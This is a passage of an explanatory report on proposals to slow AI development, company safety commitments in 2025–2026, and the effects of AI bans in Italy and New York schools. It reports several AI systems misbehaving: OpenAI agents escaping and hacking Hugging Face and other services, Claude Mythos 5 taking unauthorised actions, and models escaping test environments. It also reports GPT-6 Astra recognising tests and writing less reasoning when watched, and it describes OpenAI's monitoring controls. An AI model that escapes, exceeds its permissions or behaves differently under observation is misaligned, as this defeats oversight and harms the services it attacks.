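Lifland and the AI Futures Project would rather begin with the pause. They want the US to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing and look for ways to slow China down. Their reason is that the American lead is far shorter than the time they think safety needs.

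A pause would be a more convincing signal than a speech, because the country that pauses gives something up. It resembles the case in Fudenberg and Koh's model where one firm stops first because it expects the other to see this and follow. Stopping first works only if the other side also prefers a joint halt, and China could instead prolong the talks while its companies caught up. If the United States had a six-month lead, its officials would have only a few months to decide whether China was negotiating in good faith.

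The fallback plan only limits the damage from a wrong guess. In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes less care as its advantage shrinks, so a failed pause could leave the US in a closer and more dangerous race. But if Lifland is right that safety needs many years, a six-month lead would be too short anyway, and the US would give up little by risking it.

### A treaty against superintelligence

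Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They drafted an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The US and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country, because a halt by those two alone would last only until the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years.

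The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No restriction |

The upper limit is strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use the models that already exist.

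Verification would start with the chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips there were running existing models or training new ones, at first in person and later, perhaps, with tamper-resistant devices on the chips.

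An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. Someone cheating with one small, hidden cluster could therefore train a model in the monitored range fairly easily, but would need many more chips to train a prohibited model in a reasonable time.

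But the thresholds would soon become ineffective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² operations could do in a little over four years what takes 10²⁴ today, and nobody would be monitoring runs just below 10²². So the agreement would also prohibit research that advances general AI. Scher and colleagues think this ban could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check that the permitted training runs used no new methods.

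This is the least certain part of the plan, because researchers can develop ideas at home, without the building and power supply that a data centre needs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a covert state project might succeed. They also concede that tracking researchers and centralising chips could help an authoritarian government, though they think a private race to superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom. Because the chips would still exist, a country that openly left the agreement could start training quickly. Destroying the chips would give everyone else more warning, but would also end the safe uses of AI that the agreement is meant to protect.

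Delay has probably made verification harder already. Scher and colleagues wanted AI development to stop before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Less than a year later, Amodei said recursive self-improvement had begun. Premise 4 is therefore too strong for large training runs, which inspectors could probably detect, but much more plausible for secret research.

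### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rivals without trusting them. They argued that a country that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain by seeking dominance. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

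For this to work, a government must notice the dangerous project in time and be able to stop it, and its rival must believe it would act. Rendall and colleagues report doubts about each condition. Current measures of what AI can do are imprecise. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centres to stop something that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if AI were plainly improving itself very fast, but by then it might be too late.

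The treaty proposal also allows countries to disrupt a project as a last resort, but only after inspectors have looked for violations and diplomats have tried sanctions. A government would therefore be less likely to attack because of a mistake. Deterrence by sabotage might still discourage an open dash for superintelligence, but it gives both sides a reason to hide their best work, which makes every other kind of agreement harder.

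Rendall and colleagues prefer cooperation on safety research, which doesn't depend on verification. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the US told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and either country could share alignment methods today for the same reason. Sharing them would help a careful rival but wouldn't slow down one that thought safety work took too long.

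### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026, a White House fact sheet announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though it wasn't specifically about AI.

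InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date for the incident channel and didn't say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an escaped swarm of American agents attacked a Chinese network and the attack looked like a military operation. Scher and colleagues' own staged plan begins with modest steps to build confidence. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds, and it can't verify anything.

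Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In its official readout, China promised more cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The White House hadn't published its own account when CNA wrote about the meeting.

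If Bessent's version is right, it would reduce one of the dangers of war that Rendall and colleagues describe. It also overlaps with one of the two limits over which the Pentagon dropped Anthropic in February. But it concerns how armies use AI and wouldn't slow the development of more capable models.

Trump ruled that out after the September summit, when he told reporters that the US "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report from the same month in which he said a smart president is all that's needed to rein in AI. He has since signed the voluntary accord with six companies, so he accepts some precautions as long as they don't slow AI development.

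China hasn't offered to stop either. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that in 2025 Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, perhaps based in Shanghai, to set rules for AI, while the US rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. This makes China look more open to common rules, though proposing an organisation is easier than letting inspectors into data centres.

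CNA reports that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would have no trouble while they were both in charge. Trump has two years left in office, and his party lost both houses of Congress in November. A halt as long as Scher and colleagues want would have to continue after both men leave office.

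## What AI companies did under competitive pressure, 2025 to 2026

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has limited the pace of AI development, so American companies have had to decide for themselves how much to give up for safety. In 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their written promises depend more openly on what their rivals do. Later in 2026, both companies paused training and let in outside evaluators, and Anthropic postponed its next model. These decisions are the closest thing to a real test of the race objection, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

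### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, determine that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

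Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, sums it up as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." This summary leaves out the clause's conditions, but they are weaker than they look. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add less to the overall risk than the first did, in which case the rival's careless release would make it easier for OpenAI to conclude that its own adjustment was harmless.

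Anthropic already had a similar exception. Its original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version, released in October 2024, widened this to cover any developer about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was binding.

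In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise itself. The original wording, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes, can be set beside versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*:

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Exception for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It would "temporarily pause training" if its models outran its safety procedures | Only in an extreme emergency |
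| 2.2, May 2025 | It would "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate | If a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It would delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals had strong safeguards that it hadn't matched | Built into the promise, which covers only these two cases |

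Under its old policy, Anthropic had to justify going ahead by pointing to a careless rival, but now it can go ahead unless it has a large lead or all its rivals are careful.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was the race objection. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI describes another reason that doesn't depend on rivals. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could force the company into expensive precautions or a pause.

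Anthropic kept its existing protections but made fewer promises about later models. For example, it no longer commits to protecting model weights from theft by state-level attackers once its models reach a higher threshold, and instead recommends this protection to the whole industry. It also promised to publish an assessment of its overall risk every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and an independent trust must approve that assessment.

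Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such policies, under which developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for rivals. GovAI answers that the footnote contained the exception, but that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. That seems fair, since Anthropic had kept the right to go ahead and lost some trust when it said so plainly.

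The old policy had produced at least one short delay. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests anyway, a decision he called "painful". After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared and released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

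GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Later in 2026, however, OpenAI said publicly that it would slow or stop developing any system it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, and it could point to a recent example.

### OpenAI pauses training

The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

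OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

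OpenAI had a second reason for caution, because on August 7 it had decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level of its framework. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI used the pause to repair its defences. Engineers isolated risky work from the internet and arranged the controls so that one break-in wouldn't let a model out. They also extended monitoring, which hadn't covered every training run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules, if the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

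This monitoring may slow OpenAI down more than the two-week pause did. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. If it covered all of OpenAI's work and computing power were the only bottleneck, the same chips would get about 17% less done, equivalent to losing two months a year. The real loss must be smaller because the monitoring doesn't cover everything, but it continues for as long as the monitoring does.

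The time did less to establish whether Astra itself was safe. OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by September 11 (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), less than four weeks after the company said its largest run was on hold. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When told that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less of it down. OpenAI released the model even though the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

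Meta was speeding up as OpenAI slowed down, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it too had paused training, for several weeks, on models it hadn't released. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the pause followed two incidents at Anthropic, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. So at least two leading developers slowed down that summer, each because of what its own models had done.

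OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position by pausing. Siddiqui reports that by September 11, so many people were using Astra that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. This is evidence against the strongest version of the race objection, which holds that any company that slows down will quickly become irrelevant. But the pause was short and OpenAI had a very strong model almost ready, so this is little evidence of how a year's delay would affect a company.

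### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. on September 12. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right", Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m.

Agreeing committed them to little, because none of them promised to slow down by any particular amount. Altman wrote two days later that pacing didn't mean stopping. He said progress would stay fast but should be slower than it could be, and that competition between American companies was no excuse for recklessness, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that earlier that week he had told OpenAI's staff the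 company might slow down, perhaps along with other developers, but that some of those developers might not agree.

Altman did announce one decision that could be expensive. He said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

The companies also had political reasons to speak up. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that they had only wanted regulations that suited them,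 or that speaking up was an election stunt.

The most concrete result was that companies agreed to let in outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this in Amodei's essay, and Alberto notes that Altman soon made the same commitment for OpenAI. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House accord encouraged other companies to do something similar. But the evaluators seem to have less access than employees, and any gain in safety depends on what the companies do with the evaluators' findings.

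### A training run moves to January

Anthropic came closest to meeting Sacks's challenge. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had postponed *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The run would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, and Anthropic would postpone it further if safety work hadn't progressed far enough. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

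Amodei announced two other restrictions at the same time. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. The wait does not apply to safety research.

The postponement seems to have made some real safety and security work possible. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Some of this work began before the announcement,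 so not all of it resulted from the delay. It is also unclear from the count how many of the security problems were serious, or how many remain.

The six-week postponement does very little to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run, not the research around it. In the meantime, its researchers can look for better training methods, do more reinforcement learning on the models they already have, and use those models as assistants. When the big run begins in January, they can apply what they have learned since November.

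The estimate assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so it may miss part of the effect of moving staff. A researcher who leaves the pretraining team for a security project stops working to make models more capable while the transfer lasts. If the transfers are permanent, they could slow the company more than the change of date does.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate casts doubt on this too. If the postponement delays Anthropic's progress by a few days, it can't have shortened the company's technical lead by much more than that, although a product based on the new model may reach customers weeks later than planned. The 14-day wait, which Lifland expects to set Anthropic back weeks rather than days, is a greater sacrifice if the company keeps it up.

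It is too soon to know whether rivals will follow. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But it gave no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the delay.

### More releases and faster progress

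The companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By the end of November, OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network.

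These releases aren't strong evidence of bad faith. A model that goes on sale in November has usually been in development for months, so a company that began to slow down in September would still have had finished models to release. But the releases show that by late November the calls for a slower pace hadn't yet stopped any of the three companies from selling better models. The effects of Anthropic's postponement won't be visible until 2027. Its hold on new general releases is more likely to reduce its sales, because the hold affects finished products.

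METR reported on November 5 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It had spent August 12 to October 29 inside the company, interviewing staff and looking at internal data. According to Tech Trenches, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

A single delay can't easily offset this. Suppose the postponement had stopped all progress for six weeks. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would need another six weeks to catch up to where it would have been at the old pace with no delay. At three times the old pace it would need three weeks, and at 1.3 times it would need 20. Most of the research continued, so the actual catch-up time is much shorter.

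The finding covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that is easy to check, unlike much of the work that people do. Tech Trenches complains that some versions of Claude got worse at everyday programming during the same period. This is one customer's experience, supported by a few outside measurements, and it is compatible with fast progress on clearer tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody outside can fully check the estimate.

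Still, METR's report gives the best outside estimate of Anthropic's pace, and it indicates that Amodei's own company had been speeding up, mainly because of the kind of AI-assisted research that he wants to limit. The 14-day wait directly addresses that cause, which is a reason to care more about whether Anthropic lengthens the wait than about when pretraining starts.

### Unverified dates and financial interests

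No one outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, and outsiders may not see the run start in January. The company decides when its safety work is good enough. It also decides what counts as capability research, which is forbidden during the 14-day wait, and what counts as safety research, which is allowed. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei doesn't say in his essay whether anyone will check that the company observes the wait. Embedded evaluators could check this if Anthropic gave them the necessary records.

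One reason to believe that Anthropic did move the date is that it had already disclosed the postponement on October 26 in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. There it described the delay as a risk to investors, since safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Five weeks later Amodei presented the same delay to the public as a voluntary safety measure, and both descriptions can be accurate.

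Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares in the listing, 11 days before the essay. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss. They may even have liked it, but the rise is poor evidence of that, because a major stock index added Anthropic at the close of trading that day and funds that follow the index had to buy its shares.

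A reputation for caution could help Anthropic win customers and recruits and discourage stricter laws. Tech Trenches also reports that in October the company was promoting a much narrower bill in Congress than the one Amodei outlined in November. This doesn't make the company insincere, since people can believe in something that also benefits them, but it does make its statements weaker evidence of sincerity than its sacrifices. The strongest evidence in its favour may be its earlier decision to restrict the release of Mythos, which Amodei says probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

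The same caution applies to OpenAI, which filed confidentially for its own listing earlier in 2026. Its models had done the hacking, and it needed to reassure customers and the government when it described the summer pause. Its account is more credible than a general promise because it is fairly specific about which work stopped and why, and because the company admits to gaps in monitoring. But outsiders can't confirm the dates or the 20% estimate.

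### Which practices spread

Amodei's claim about a race to the top is that responsible practices spread because competitors want the same recruits, customers and good press. Imitation isn't the only possible cause. If it is the main one, a practice should spread after one company adopts it, even without a new law or an accident. If regulation is responsible, companies should change when governments start making demands. If companies share the same alarm, several should change at about the same time after something goes wrong. The record contains some of each:

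| Practice | Who adopted it, and when | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Anthropic in 2023, then 11 other companies | Imitation, then government pressure |
| Exceptions for careless rivals | Anthropic in 2024, OpenAI in 2025 | Competition, perhaps imitation |
| Public risk reports | Anthropic in 2026, also OpenAI and sometimes Google | Imitation or regulation |
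| Pauses in training | OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 | Alarm |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic in September 2026, OpenAI soon after | Imitation, alarm and politics |
| Postponed pretraining and a 14-day wait | Anthropic in autumn 2026 | No sign yet that they have spread |

Safety frameworks are the best example for Amodei's argument. Anthropic published the first one, and GovAI says that these voluntary frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, so some of them may have acted because ministers asked rather than because they were losing recruits to Anthropic.

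Anthropic's influence on other companies' risk reports is harder to establish. In its analysis of Anthropic's February policy, GovAI wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. By December, Mowshowitz had praised reports from OpenAI and, on some occasions, Google. But California's law requires regular reports on catastrophic risk, and European rules call for something similar, so the companies might have written them anyway.

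The pauses in training look much more like alarm, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped after their own models had misbehaved. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had both seen models escape from test environments, and that AISI had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during cyber tests. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had changed how developers thought about scaling up safely. The employees' July letter is further evidence of this, since people at competing companies signed it within weeks of the breach.

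OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is the quickest case of one company matching another. It copied a specific practice soon after Anthropic announced it, so imitation must be part of the explanation. But the recruiting mechanism that Amodei describes would take longer to work, so public attention and pressure from Congress more likely explain the speed. OpenAI might also have resisted the idea if its own models hadn't escaped two months earlier.

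Mowshowitz also doubts the recruiting mechanism because people who want a job at Anthropic may praise whichever practice they think the company is proud of, which could give rivals a false idea of what attracts talent. He thinks the effects are usually good, but his larger objection is that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers this a poor exchange because he thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate.

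Imitation can also spread weaker practices. OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals six months after Anthropic had widened its own, though it isn't clear whether OpenAI copied the idea or reached it under the same pressure. The more demanding forms of restraint in 2026 came mainly from these two companies, whose models had just frightened their own staff, but the race objection is mostly about the companies that care least about safety. Mowshowitz expects that Meta or xAI could fairly easily satisfy a law requiring risk reports from everyone without becoming any safer.

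## What happened where AI was banned

Anthropic and OpenAI decided when to slow down and when to resume. A ban takes that decision away from the people it covers, and some of them look for a way round it. Since 2023 a national regulator, school districts and employers have temporarily banned AI tools, and in November 2026 California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways. The race objection is about rivals who carry on developing AI, but in most of these cases the people who might carry on were users of the banned tools.

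### Italy blocks ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and Italians lost access to ChatGPT on April 1. The regulator argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models.

Less than two weeks later, the Garante's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) set conditions for OpenAI's return. By April 30, OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and correct or delete false statements about them. It also had to ask users their age, and to introduce a proper age check by the end of September.

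The service returned on April 28. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists OpenAI's changes, which included a fuller privacy policy, a way to erase inaccurate information, and a form that let all European users keep their chats out of training. Users also had to confirm that they were over 13 and, if they were minors, that they had parental consent, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023). Children could lie about this, so the block led to useful privacy controls, some of them for people outside Italy, but little immediate protection for children.

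The Garante achieved less with its later penalty. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The Court of Rome annulled the order in March 2026 because of a dispute over jurisdiction, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

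### Evasion and output during the Italian block

Researchers couldn't count how many Italians stopped using ChatGPT, so they looked for signs that people were evading the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. On the first working day, Italian Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's relative scale of 0 to 100. Over the week, about 9% more people than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location.

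The extra VPN searches faded within days, but someone who has installed a VPN has no reason to search for one again. *Beyond Code* (2025), another analysis of the Italian ban, also found that VPN searches rose during the block and returned to their usual level afterwards. Some use therefore probably continued undetected through VPNs, though neither measure shows how much.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They compared the change in Italians' output after the block with the change in Austria and France. For two working days, Italians who listed a company or other organisation on their profile were about half as likely as usual to release a new version of their software. Then the effect disappeared. Releases are rare, so the chance of one on a given day fell by only 1.2 percentage points, from a usual 2.4%. Broader measures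 of the same programmers' activity didn't change significantly.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, and reached a different conclusion. They followed over 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before and after the block. They found no significant change in overall output. Italians closed fewer *issues* (reported bugs and other tasks), but people with newer accounts were roughly 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

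One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, and beginners were bad at spotting them. ChatGPT may also have distracted people. *Beyond Code*, however, found an 8.7% fall in productivity in one of its analyses, so it is uncertain how much the block harmed the average programmer. People who evaded the block would make any effect look smaller. Programmers could also still use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

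ChatGPT was four months old when it was blocked, and a similar block today would take away much more capable tools. The estimates of lost output are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a new ban on output, but the evidence of evasion is probably still relevant, since VPNs haven't become harder to use.

### New York's schools restrict AI twice

In January 2023, New York City's public schools put ChatGPT on a list of restricted websites, alongside Netflix and YouTube. Education Week (2023) reported that officials were worried about cheating and that Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked the site. New York's schools could request access, and students could still use ChatGPT on their own devices at home.

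David Banks, then the schools chancellor, reversed the policy that May. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, Banks (2023) blamed the block on "knee-jerk fear". He described a Queens middle school where students were checking ChatGPT's answers for accuracy and teachers were trying AI for lesson plans and grading. He gave no figures on cheating, so his account doesn't show whether the block had reduced it.

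Three years later the district moved in the opposite direction. Its first AI guidelines, published in March 2026, restricted nothing, according to *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026). Parents campaigned for a moratorium, and a majority of the City Council endorsed a pause. On September 2 Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced that children from preschool to eighth grade could not use generative AI at school for a year. The rule covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026).

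New York City Public Schools blocks ChatGPT and Claude for students in every grade, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. High schools may use AI in career courses and in five supervised pilots, which together can include up to 50,000 students. Teachers may plan lessons with AI but may not grade with it. Students with disabilities and those learning English keep the tools they need.

The district has the most control over companies that want to sell to it. It flagged 38 products, and Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) shows how difficult it was to decide which products the ban covered. Officials dropped Amira, a reading tutor in more than 200 schools, because it couldn't work without AI. They also ended students' access to a chatbot the district had built with Microsoft. But several companies insisted that their products contained none of the generative AI the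 city had banned, and officials didn't explain how they had decided. Other companies switched off their AI features and kept their contracts.

Google refused to do the same. It doesn't offer schools a version of its search engine without AI, and says it will withdraw Search in the new year from schools that prohibit its AI tools. By December 3 the district had blocked those tools on school devices without Google's help, according to Chalkbeat's *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* (2026). Some parents said their children could still use the tools. The district is considering other search engines, but its schools rely heavily on Google Classroom, which would make leaving Google difficult.

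The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district has been blocking generative AI on student devices in every grade while it writes a policy. The district removes Google's AI summaries with another company's filter. Several other districts have also blocked Google's AI tools, so Google may find it harder to resist the pressure than if New York were acting alone.

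Nobody can yet say how much the New York moratorium has reduced AI use. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that city officials had admitted having little hard data on schools' AI use beforehand. Experts expected schools to struggle with homework, which is harder to monitor than school software (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*). Students complained that staff were still using AI to make slideshows, quizzes and a large poster of a school mascot, which the rules seem to allow (Gould, 2026, *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms*).

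A coalition of students, parents, staff and experts will recommend what to do next in April 2027. It will have some evidence from the high school pilots, but those cover older students than the moratorium does. Without a baseline, the coalition may have to base its recommendations for younger children mainly on what teachers and parents report.

### Who obeys a classroom ban

Even when a ban reduces use, some people may be much more likely to comply than others. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, surveyed 595 students at a leading Norwegian business school between November 2023 and April 2024. They asked each student to imagine an eight-week course that ended with an in-person written exam. They randomly told some students that the professor allowed ChatGPT during coursework and others that the professor forbade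 it, then asked how likely they were to use it.

| Students who intended to use ChatGPT | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 87.3% | 66.7% |
| Women | 82.8% | 45.6% |

Men made up about 55% of the sample, so the ban lowered intended use overall from roughly 85% to 57%. Most students would still have used ChatGPT, and far more women than men would have obeyed the ban. Women with the highest admission grades were especially likely to comply, while men intended to use it whatever their grades.

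About 52% of the men and 44% of the women disagreed that professors could easily tell when someone had used ChatGPT. Men were also less likely to consider using it cheating. In a course where many students doubt they would be caught, a ban puts honest students at a disadvantage if ChatGPT helps with the work, but protects them if ChatGPT stops people from learning. The experiment can't show which is the case.

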